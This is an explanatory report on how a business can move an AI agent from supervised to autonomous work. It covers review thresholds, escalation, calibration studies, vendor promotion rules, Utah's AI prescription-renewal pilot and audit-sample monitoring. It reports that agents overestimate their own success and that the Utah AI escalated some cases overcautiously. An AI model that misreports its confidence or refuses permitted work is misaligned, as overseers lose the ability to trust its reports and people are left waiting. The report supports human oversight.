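| Task | Cost of an error | Can the shop undo it? | Review pays above | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a delivery question | €15 | Mostly, with a second email | 19% | The agent replies, and people check a sample |
| Changing a delivery address | €34 | Until the parcel leaves | 8.4% | The agent acts, and people check before dispatch |
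| Refunding up to €50 | €150 | Sometimes | 1.9% | A person approves until the record is good enough |
| Refunding €5,000 to a new bank account | €5,000 | No | 0.06% | A person always approves |
| Advising whether damaged goods are safe | Not priced | No | Not applicable | A person always approves |

The 19% in the first row means only that reading every delivery reply costs more than it saves, not that the error rate is acceptable. The shop should still hold the agent to its staff's error rate, and if the agent does worse, the prompt or the order lookup probably needs fixing. If the shop has set a 1% limit on wrong refunds, that limit applies instead of the 1.9%.

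Giving the whole agent a single level of autonomy would ignore these differences. If the agent gets 99% of delivery questions right but only 90% of refunds, and refunds are 15% of its work, its overall score is almost 98%. A manager who saw only that figure might let it issue refunds without review.

Splitting the record by task leaves fewer reviewed drafts for each task, so evidence builds up more slowly. Some emails also involve more than one task. For example, "Where is my parcel? If it won't arrive by Friday, cancel it and refund me" combines a delivery question with a refund request. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) observes that many customer-service requests are straightforward, but that a meaningful share are difficult because they involve linked goals, fallback instructions, confirmations or changes to records.

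The shop should therefore sort drafts by what they would do, not by the subject of the email. A draft that proposes a refund goes to a person even if the customer also asked about delivery. When a draft does several things, the strictest review rule for any of them applies to the whole draft. Software outside the agent should enforce these rules, because an agent that misreads an email may also put its draft in the wrong category.

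### Handing over the doubtful cases

Within a task, the shop can also let the agent act on cases where it is confident and escalate the rest to a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with experiments, traces this idea to the reject option that C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. In Chow's setting, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *λ*, which is less than ½, for declining to answer. The best policy is to answer only when the probability of being right is at least 1 − *λ*. For the shop's refunds, *λ* is 2/150, so the agent should act alone only if it is at least 98.7% likely to be right.

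Chow's rule gives declining a fixed cost, but a reviewer who takes over may also make a mistake. A later approach, learning to defer, includes the expert's own errors. The agent should hand over a case when its expected loss is larger than the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If reviewers miss a share 1 − *s* of errors, the shop should escalate when

*pC* > (1 − *s*)*pC* + *r*,

which simplifies to *psC* > *r*. This is the cost rule again, except that *p* is now the chance of an error in one particular draft. With a sensitivity of 0.7, the required confidence drops slightly, to 98.1%.

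Selective prediction means answering only some cases. An operator judges it by its coverage, the share of cases the agent handles alone, and by the error rate among those cases. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both. For example, the shop might find that 300 of 400 test drafts are above 95% confidence, and that six of these are faulty. With a threshold of 99%, perhaps only 200 drafts would qualify, and one would be faulty. The error rate would fall from 2% to 0.5%, but people would have to read another 100 drafts.

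When an agent should ask for help depends on more than risk. Lin and colleagues point out that two cases can be equally likely to fail when only one is easy to rescue. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents and people share work, gives the example of a customer with two open orders who mentions cancelling only one. The agent sends a colleague a short question with a set of possible answers, then finishes the task itself. This takes less of the colleague's time than a full review. The protocol also has a default for when nobody answers in time, which in this example should be to cancel nothing.

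When the agent escalates a whole case, the protocol has it state the type of reason, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies. If half of the shop's escalations concerned conflicting policies, the prompt would need revising.

### Setting the threshold from graded cases

The agent's stated confidence may not match its real accuracy. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish between how well a confidence score ranks good attempts above bad ones and how accurate it is as a probability. They argue that handing cases to people depends on accurate probabilities. An operator who applies Chow's rule directly does need them, since attempts with a stated confidence of 98.7% must be correct 98.7% of the time. But an operator with enough graded cases can choose the threshold by counting the errors above it, which only requires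 a good ranking.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee. It uses LLM judges that choose the better of two responses, and the target is for them to agree with people at least, say, 85% of the time on cases above the threshold. The method takes about 500 cases that people have already judged. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate among the cases above the threshold, and it stops before this bound passes 15%. In the paper's main tests, the chosen threshold meets the target with a probability of at least 90%.

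They tested this 1,000 times on Chatbot Arena, each time with a different random split of the data:

| How the threshold was chosen | Runs that reached 85% agreement | Cases judged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated probability, taken at face value | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4's observed agreement on the graded cases, without a bound | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Jung and colleagues' method, with three models | 91.0% | 63.2% |

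The method passes a case from a cheap model to a stronger one when the cheap model isn't confident enough. It measures confidence by how well repeated answers agree, instead of using the confidence the model states. The model judges each case several times, with a different set of example judgements each time, and confidence is low when the answers conflict. With GPT-4, this roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy.

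The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the graded ones. When Jung and colleagues graded responses from one set of models and tested on responses from others, the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. Switching models is a milder change than a shop starting to sell gift cards, though. The guarantee also covers only the average of all accepted cases, so results for one kind of email could be much worse.

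The targets were also far lower than an operator would want for serious errors. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the refunds above a threshold are wrong, the shop would need at least 299 graded refunds above it, all correct. So even with escalation, the shop still has to collect evidence about rare errors.

### How well agents know when they are wrong

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. The same models then reviewed the finished work and estimated the probability that it was correct. The last column gives the chance that a successful attempt received a higher estimate than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

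| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The poor ranking matters more than the inflated estimates. An operator can correct estimates that are too high by comparing them with past results, but no threshold can separate good work from bad if both get the same scores. Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, so it didn't help tell them apart. It seemed to help somewhat for the other two models, but the differences were not statistically significant.

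A stronger model isn't necessarily better calibrated. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 300 questions that required looking up several documents. Gemini answered 72% correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, but its confidence was further from its accuracy than Qwen's was, and it was overconfident at every step. Its confidence was still somewhat useful, because it ranked successful attempts above failed ones better than counting the steps taken did.

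Agents may also fail to notice that they lack information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled several details in each of 300 software and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. With full information, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three tries. When they had to notice the gaps and ask, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved about 39%. Its questions covered 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% of those in the software tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex's questions covered only 14% in the database tasks and 24% in the software tasks.

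Success fell partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass the test. But the shop's agent has the same weakness, since it has no sign that a refund may be wrong when the order lookup leaves out a voucher.

Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent in a simulated household for confidence that matched its results, and the average gap between the two fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. If this is true of other agents, confidence is more useful for finding difficult kinds of email than for finding a wrong refund among many similar refunds.

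Most of these tests involved tasks with many more steps than an email reply, and most used models that have since been replaced. The shop can test its own agent by recording a confidence score with each draft during the supervised period, then comparing the scores of accepted and faulty drafts. Until the scores reliably distinguish the two, it should rely on checks that don't depend on the agent's confidence. It could escalate every draft in which the refund differs from the amount paid, a lookup failed, or two runs of the agent propose different actions. Lin and colleagues suggest that coarse limits on what an agent may do can contain the worst harm when its confidence is unreliable.

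### The promotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice*

Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, set out a rule for when each of an agent's skills may move to a higher level of autonomy. At the first level, the agent only observes. At the second, it produces drafts in isolation. At the third, its drafts take effect once a person approves them, and at the fourth, it acts alone while people handle exceptions. The largest step for the shop is the last one, when people stop approving each draft.

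The rule divides a skill's outputs into separate windows of *N* consecutive drafts. The correction rate of a window is the share of its drafts that a person had to correct. After the first level, a skill moves up only if all of these hold:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The correction rate is at or below a fixed ceiling.
3. If the operator has a validated automatic scorer, a required share of the window's drafts reach its pass mark.
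4. A person has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded this.

A skill moves down automatically, without authorisation, if its correction rate rises above a second limit or the agent meets cases too unlike the ones it knows. To move back up, the skill must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

The first condition would block an agent that needed no corrections in four windows in a row, because its rate can't fall below zero, even though an agent whose rate fell from 5% to 3% could be promoted. Meeting the condition is also weak evidence of improvement. With windows of 100 drafts and a constant correction rate of 3%, a window will have fewer corrections than the one three earlier about 42% of the time by chance. A better condition would be that the rate hasn't clearly risen, since the fixed ceiling already excludes agents that aren't good enough yet.

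Weber and Taneja give no values for the window size, the ceiling or the demotion limit, although the protection depends on them. An agent that needs correction 10% of the time has a 12% chance of a window with no corrections if *N* is 20, and almost no chance if *N* is 200. The ceiling also applies to the observed rate rather than an upper confidence bound, so a poor agent can look excellent in a small window. The rule counts every correction equally, whether the reviewer changed a greeting or fixed a wrong refund.

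Demotion also can work only if people keep checking a random sample of the agent's work. Without that sample, people see only exceptions once the agent acts alone, so they can't measure a correction rate for all its work.

The pilot doesn't test any of this, because no skill was promoted or demoted during it. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and a language model scored the answers. The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 when the system had the expert's methods as well as her documents. It fell to 0.93 when the topics changed, and recovered after the system switched to another way of producing answers.

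### Two vendors' proposals

AWS and GitLab both sell software for running agents, and neither offers measurements of how well its scheme works. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* proposes a trust score from 0 to 100, based on the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy has a weight of 25%, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. The score places the agent in one of four tiers, from reading data only (0 to 40) to full access with checks afterwards (91 to 100). To enter a tier, the agent must score five points above the tier's lower limit for the whole 50-action window. It moves down at once if its safety score falls below a separate minimum.

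The separate safety minimum prevents good scores elsewhere from making up for dangerous behaviour, but they can still make up for poor accuracy. An agent with 84% accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 96, enough for the top tier. It could have answered 42 delivery questions correctly and got all eight of its refunds wrong. Wrong refunds might also lower its safety score, but AWS doesn't say what the safety minimum is. Even 50 actions without an error would leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the error rate.

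The scheme's enforcement is more useful to the shop than its score. A gateway outside the agent checks every tool use against the operator's rules and blocks any they don't permit. The shop could use such a gateway and set separate permissions for each task.

GitLab advises that once a workflow step has met its written threshold, teams should regularly ask why the agent doesn't yet have more autonomy there. Otherwise, a team may go on reading delivery replies for years because nobody has thought to stop. But asking this regularly could also pressure reviewers to agree, and GitLab warns that a checkpoint where people approve everything is worse than none.

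| | What moves up | Evidence | Who or what promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | One skill | Correction rate and, if available, an automatic score | A person, once the figures allow it |
| AWS | The whole agent | A weighted score over 50 actions | The score |
| GitLab | One step of a workflow | A success rate that the operator chooses | A regular review |

### Should a rule promote the agent, or a person?

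A numerical rule applies the same standard to every task, and the operator can set it before seeing the results. A manager who is behind on her budget then can't lower the standard in a busy week. A rule also removes a manager's incentive to be too cautious. She may wait too long to let the agent issue refunds alone, because her colleagues would remember that she approved it if the agent made an expensive mistake, while nobody complains about the few hours of staff time the shop loses each week to review.

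But a rule can use only the figures it receives. Those won't show, for example, that corrections fell because the best reviewer was on holiday, or that the shop will start selling gift cards on Monday. A person can find out such things and delay the decision. She can also explain it and take responsibility for it, which matters to a customer who lost money and wants to know why no one checked. But her approval adds little if automation bias leads her to sign whenever the dashboard turns green.

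For tasks that can lead to serious errors, the shop should require both that the figures meet the written rule and that a named person then signs off. She may refuse or delay, but she may not waive the rule. She should be someone who answers for wrong refunds, not someone whose budget benefits from fewer reviewers. She should record the task, the prompt and model versions, the evidence, any limit on amounts, and her reasons. For delivery questions, where an error costs €15, automatic promotion is reasonable if people continue to check a sample.

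Demotion, which puts a task back under review, should be automatic for every task because a mistaken demotion is cheap. Needlessly reviewing the shop's 60 weekly refunds costs €120 a week until someone corrects the mistake, while waiting for a manager to return from holiday when 10% of refunds are wrong costs about €900 a week.

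## What happened when Utah set criteria for an AI that renews prescriptions?

In October 2025, the state of Utah agreed to let an AI from Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions. Doctors would approve every renewal at first and later check only a sample. State and federal law don't technically allow an AI to handle prescriptions, but according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The state has published its plan for reducing review, some early results and its replies to critics.

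### What the AI may renew

The signed contract, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, covers only medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). For example, a patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets proves her identity online and photographs the bottle. The AI checks the label against records of dispensed medicines in the Surescripts network, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

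The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It may renew only the 192 medicines on an attached list, which fall into nine classes, including antidepressants and blood thinners. It must pass a case to a doctor if the information conflicts, for example if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

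### Three phases and no pass mark

Part 3C of the company's proposal, which is part of the agreement, sets out how review should shrink:

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor checks the AI's decision | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, every time | How often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
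| 2 | The next 1,000 | Afterwards, every time | The same, and how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Afterwards, for 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, and patient satisfaction and waiting time |

The agreement lists these measures as "benchmarks" but sets no required value for any of them. Taken literally, the agreement ends phase one with the 250th patient, whatever the doctors have found. The state can still end the agreement at any time and for any reason. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter from the Utah Department of Commerce to the state's medical board, adds that the AI must show "consistent safety" before phase two but doesn't define the term.

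Without a defined standard, officials can refuse to promote a system if the results from its first 250 patients are worrying, but they can also decide what counts as safe after seeing those results. The rule suggested for the shop, a written threshold plus a named person's approval, would prevent the latter.

#### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions per class?

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that relied on reporting by Politico, described a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The signed agreement is the better authority, and parts 2B and 3C both put the number at 250 patients without mentioning classes. The state may amend the plan in writing, so it could have changed the number later, but its April letter mentions no such change.

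The press version would mean 2,250 reviewed prescriptions across the nine classes. The agreement's 250 patients, if spread evenly, would give about 28 per class. Even if all 28 renewals in a class were free of serious errors, the AI could still be making serious errors in up to 10% of that class's renewals.

### What 250 clean cases would show

By the earlier calculation, 250 cases without a serious error are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals.

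The 1.2% bound assumes that the AI recommended renewal for all 250 patients. In the early cases, it recommended renewal 72% of the time and passed the rest to a doctor. If each patient made one request, about 180 would have had a recommended renewal, and the bound would be 1.7%. Some patients come back for a second or third medicine, which adds cases, but these may not be independent because a patient who misreports her health once may do so every time. The bound also assumes that the reviewing doctors catch every serious error. The agreement doesn't require any test of this, such as planting errors to see whether the doctors catch them.

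If doctors found no seriously wrong renewals through phase two, with 1,250 patients, the bound would fall to 0.24%. But in phase two, doctors review prescriptions only after the AI has issued them. If the true rate were 1.2%, the 1,000 patients in that phase would receive about 12 seriously wrong renewals before a doctor saw them, assuming one renewal each. A doctor could still phone a patient and stop the medicine, so the timing of the review matters a great deal. The April letter promises review "soon after" the prescription is issued but sets no deadline.

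It is unknown whether a rate of 1.2% would be worse than ordinary practice. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that covering doctors often approve renewal requests from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most US states may give some emergency refills based on dispensing records alone. These are reasonable arguments against demanding perfection. But the agreement doesn't provide for measuring how often ordinary renewals go wrong, so the state can't use that error rate as its standard.

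### The first published results

In May 2026, the state released results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. Without that number, nobody can put an error bar on the percentages. Applied to 1,000 imaginary requests, they would work out like this:

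| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| **The AI recommended renewal (72%)** | **720** |
| The first doctor agreed (91% of the 720) | 655 |
| The first doctor wanted more information, but a second would have renewed | 43 |
| Neither doctor would have renewed on the information available | 22 |
| **The AI passed the case to a doctor (28%)** | **280** |
| The doctor agreed that this was right (69% of the 280) | 193 |
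| The doctor thought the AI was overcautious (31% of the 280) | 87 |

The first or second doctor found renewal appropriate in 698 cases (655 plus 43), or 97% of those in which the AI recommended it. This is not an accuracy rate, because a second opinion could only raise the figure. The second doctor saw a case only if the first had asked for more information. No second doctor reviewed the 655 renewals that the first accepted, and one might have questioned some of them.

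The first doctor objected to 9% of the recommendations, and the second overruled about two-thirds of those objections, or 6% of the total. If the second doctor had read every case and been exactly as strict as the first, they should have objected to roughly another 6% that the first accepted. On this rough estimate, the approval rate would be 97% if one approval is enough, 91% if only the first doctor's opinion counts, and 85% if both must approve.

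On this assumption, the two doctors would have agreed with each other in 88% of cases, including the 3% to which both objected. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, claims that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, which fits this result. The slides don't include the figures behind the claim, and second opinions on only the disputed cases can't establish it.

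These rates don't measure whether the patients should have had the medicine. The doctors judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so they also lacked any fact it had failed to collect. The state's memorandum gives examples of what a full medical record might add, such as a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for a patient on certain antidepressants. If the patient doesn't mention the diagnosis, the AI and both doctors could agree on the wrong decision. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in their agreeing with the AI.

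In its application, the company had reported higher agreement from its own study of 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of those cases, although its first diagnosis matched in only 81%. The pilot's 91% agreement doesn't contradict the study, because urgent care is a different task and the pilot's doctors could ask for more information instead of giving their own plan. But the lower figure suggests that the state was right not to treat the study as evidence about renewals.

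#### Incidents and risk ratings

About three months into the pilot, the state reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the cases in which its AI and a doctor disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". But the company did the rating itself, and the ratings cover only errors that a doctor noticed.

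An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. This conclusion doesn't fully cover a patient who gives false answers to get a medicine that is no longer safe for her.

#### Should the AI become less cautious?

The 87 overcautious escalations in the example take up doctors' time and make patients wait. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. But the state, in its data sheet, described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

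If tuning turned all 87 into recommendations, the AI would recommend 807 renewals instead of 720, and about one in nine would be of a kind it used to send to a doctor. The existing record of recommended renewals contains few such cases. That record would also come from a slightly different version of the AI, just as the shop's record comes from an older prompt after each edit. Under the agreement, the company is expected to keep improving the AI during the pilot, but there is no rule for when a change restarts the count of 250.

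### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the program immediately. They argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without one, they said, a patient may spend months or years on an outdated treatment. The *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer group, makes a similar case and rejects the idea that renewals are low-risk paperwork.

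The state refused the next day. Officials wrote that the program already met the ordinary standard of care because a doctor was still approving every renewal. They added that they received detailed monthly reports, could change or cancel the pilot, and wanted the board to help review the data. They also noted that the board is only advisory.

The reply defends phase one well, as long as the reviewers read carefully. It is less convincing on the board's main objection, which is about what happens once no doctor makes the decision. The state answered that objection with its promise that the AI would first have to be proven safe. But without a definition of "safe", the board couldn't tell whether it would accept the proof. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

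### What the state changed during the pilot

On 6 May 2026, the state's AI office proposed several changes in its memorandum, starting with medical records. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected, but not her laboratory results or what her doctor wrote at her last visit. The office conceded that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

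The office considered requiring either access to the patient's records or a free video appointment. It rejected this requirement because it could exclude the people the pilot might help most. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. The office instead recommended that Doctronic be required to suggest both options and record why a patient declines.

The office argued that a strict requirement would add little safety because the list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. But the same memorandum notes that kidney function is relevant to metformin, a diabetes medicine on the list, and proposes blood tests for several others:

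| Medicine | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list, and other medicines of the same type with it |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding and related risks before every refill, and send any "yes" to a doctor. Require current laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year |
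| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew short courses automatically. Require a visit at 60 days for long-term prednisone, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days |

Another objection in the memorandum concerned Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice. The office wanted Doctronic to remove that clause and exempt renewals in the pilot from its limit on damages, which was the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

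The slides for the medical board list four improvements to the pilot: clearer liability terms, better use of medical records, new procedures for certain medicines and the removal of one medicine. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state removed two medicines but doesn't name them. The memorandum names only flecainide. The slides are undated, so the state may have removed a second medicine after making them.

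These changes came from experts who read the list and asked what could go wrong with each medicine. Counting errors would probably not have led to them, because with 192 medicines and 250 patients, each medicine would come up about once on average, and phase one might easily end without a request for flecainide. The shop could also go through its types of email with someone who knows the business, instead of waiting for a rare one to cause harm.

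### Scope creep

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford University, describes most of the medicines on the current list as low-risk. She is more worried about scope creep, in which approval of one use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone had planned. In a commentary that TechTarget summarises, she adds that vendors may make major changes to an accepted tool without facing the scrutiny it first received. She also found the contract unclear about how far Doctronic would be responsible for errors that injure patients.

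She has turned out to be partly right. The state soon approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. In October 2026 it announced three more clinical pilots, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One of these, from Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals and lets an AI write first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. The slides mention about 40 more proposals. Doctronic hopes to add injectable medicines to its list once its system has proved safe.

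But the newer agreements are stricter in some respects. The Utah Department of Commerce has published the figures for Legion, while HealthDay and Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* describe the October pilots:

| Company | Doctor approves first | Doctor checks afterwards | Later checks | Condition for less review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | "Consistent safety" |
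| Legion Health | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | A random sample each month | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| August AI, which renews medicines for long-term conditions | 250 refills | 1,000 refills | At least 5% in each class of medicine | Written approval from the state |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 400 patients | At least 10% a month | Separate approval from the state |

Nolla also met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. August AI's sample covers each class of medicine, so the reviews aren't limited to the most common ones.

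Unlike Doctronic's, Legion's agreement with Utah sets a pass mark. Legion must exceed 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short if the state counted agreement in the same way. Anyone can check whether Legion has met the standard, and officials can't quietly lower it.

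The 98% threshold also has weaknesses. With four disagreements in 250, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3.6%, and one of the four could be a serious error. If two doctors agree only about 88% of the time, an excellent system may struggle to reach 98% unless its reviewers side with it in doubtful cases. Doctors may agree more often about Legion's narrower range of medicines, but a company that depends on 98% agreement still has a reason to prefer reviewers who rarely object. A better condition would combine a moderate agreement rate with a strict limit on serious errors, as judged by doctors the company doesn't pay.

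### The position in late 2026

Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) also reported that a doctor had to approve every renewal. The published figures don't show whether this was because fewer than 250 patients had used the system or because the state had kept full review in place for longer than the agreement required.

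The state has begun an independent evaluation, which includes checking the data that Doctronic reported, but it doesn't appear to have published any findings. At its three-month update, it had not found solid evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Patients and pharmacists had mentioned some benefits, such as service at any hour and in several languages.

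The agreement's first year ended on 24 October 2026. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to 12 months, and HealthDay wrote in early November that the state had kept the program. The state doesn't appear to have announced an extension or a date for phase two.

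## What should be monitored once drafts are no longer reviewed?

Once the agent acts alone, no reviewer can catch a wrong refund before it reaches the customer, and the shop finds out only if someone notices afterwards. The shop also loses its weekly count of rejected drafts, so the agent could get worse without any figure changing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent now sends all 400 weekly emails without review, although in practice safety questions and very large refunds would still go to a person.

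### Why complaints aren't enough

A steady number of complaints is weak evidence that the agent is still doing well, because people are likely to report only some kinds of mistake. A customer may write back about receiving €5 too little but probably won't about receiving €5 too much, and a neighbour whose phone number the agent gave away doesn't know that he has anything to complain about.

Asking customers for feedback is of limited help. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on the views of more than 250 workshop participants and a review of 87 papers. One participant warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. The report also notes that verdicts on whether a deployed system was right are often late, expensive or missing.

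Software can easily count certain events across all 400 emails, such as how often the agent issues a refund, how often a lookup fails and how many customers write again within three days. A sudden change in one of these counts is a reason to look closer, but none of them measures whether the replies were right. If the agent started refusing valid refunds, the shop would pay out less in refunds, and a manager might mistake that for an improvement.

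Participants in the NIST workshops wanted baselines for such figures, and thresholds at which a deviation should trigger a review. The supervised period gives an operator the baselines. If the agent proposed refunds in 13% to 17% of emails each week while people were reading every draft, a week at 25% is worth investigating.

### What twenty checks a week can detect

People still have to read some of the agent's work to find out how often it is wrong. An audit sample is a random share of unreviewed outputs that people check afterwards. If the shop checks 5% of its 400 weekly emails, people read 20 emails a week, which takes 40 minutes.

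Suppose the share of emails with a serious error rises from 1% to 5%, and auditors catch 70% of the serious errors they read. Each check then has a 3.5% chance of revealing one, and the chance that a week's 20 checks reveal at least one is 1 − 0.965²⁰, or about 51%. About 20 emails with serious errors go out that week. On average, the shop waits two weeks for the first finding, and about 40 such emails have gone out by then.

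| Emails checked each week | Reading time | Chance of finding a serious error if the rate is 1% | Chance if the rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 minutes | 13% | 51% |
| 40 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 24% | 76% |
| 80 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 43% | 94% |
| 400 | 13 hours 20 minutes | 94% | Almost 100% |

Even if nothing has changed, auditors who check 20 emails a week will find a serious error about one week in eight (third column), so a single finding doesn't show that the agent has got worse. The shop should still correct that error and look for its cause.

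These figures depend on careful auditors, and people tend to miss more errors when most of the emails they check are fine. If sensitivity fell from 70% to 40%, the chance of finding anything in the bad week would drop from 51% to 33%, and the record would look better. The shop therefore needs to keep planting known errors among the audited emails. Software should pick the sample at random, because staff would probably choose emails that look interesting or quick to read. An LLM judge could also read all 400 and flag some for a person, but the random sample should continue in case the judge and the agent make the same mistakes.

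### Checking refunds more often

The shop has a better chance of finding a serious error with 20 checks if it reads more of the emails where such errors are likely. Suppose 60 of the 400 emails involve refunds, and those 60 contain 16 of the bad week's 20 serious errors. A random sample of 20 would include about three refund emails. If the shop instead checks 15 refund emails and five others, its chance of finding at least one serious error rises from 51% to 96%, and the checks still take 40 minutes.

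The gain depends on guessing correctly where the errors will be. If the agent handles refunds well but starts giving out neighbours' phone numbers in delivery replies, all 20 errors might be among the other 340 emails. Five checks there have only a 19% chance of finding at least one.

A risk-weighted sample also needs adjusting before it can be used to calculate an overall error rate. Each checked refund stands for four refunds (60 / 15), while each of the other checked emails stands for 68 (340 / 5). One serious error among those five would give an estimate of 68 bad emails that week, which is far too unstable to act on. A shop with an hour and twenty minutes for checking could take 20 emails at random from everything and another 20 from refunds alone. The random sample would estimate the overall rate, and the extra refunds would give earlier warning of the most expensive errors.

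### Adding up weak evidence with a CUSUM chart

Suppose auditors find one serious error in week 6, one in week 8 and one in week 9. None of these weeks is alarming alone, but three errors in four weeks might be. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up such evidence from week to week. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it for industrial quality control in 1954. A simple version for the shop's 20 checks works like this:

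1. Start with a score of 0.
2. Each week, add 3 points for every serious error that auditors found, and subtract 1.
3. If the result is below 0, set it to 0.
4. If the score reaches 5, raise the alarm.

| Week | Serious errors found | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 − 1, set to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 + 3 − 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 − 1, set to 0 | 0 |
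| 6 | 1 | 0 + 3 − 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 + 3 − 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 + 3 − 1 | **5: alarm** |

The error in week 2 was isolated, and two weeks without errors brought the score back to 0. The later errors came too close together for the score to return to 0.

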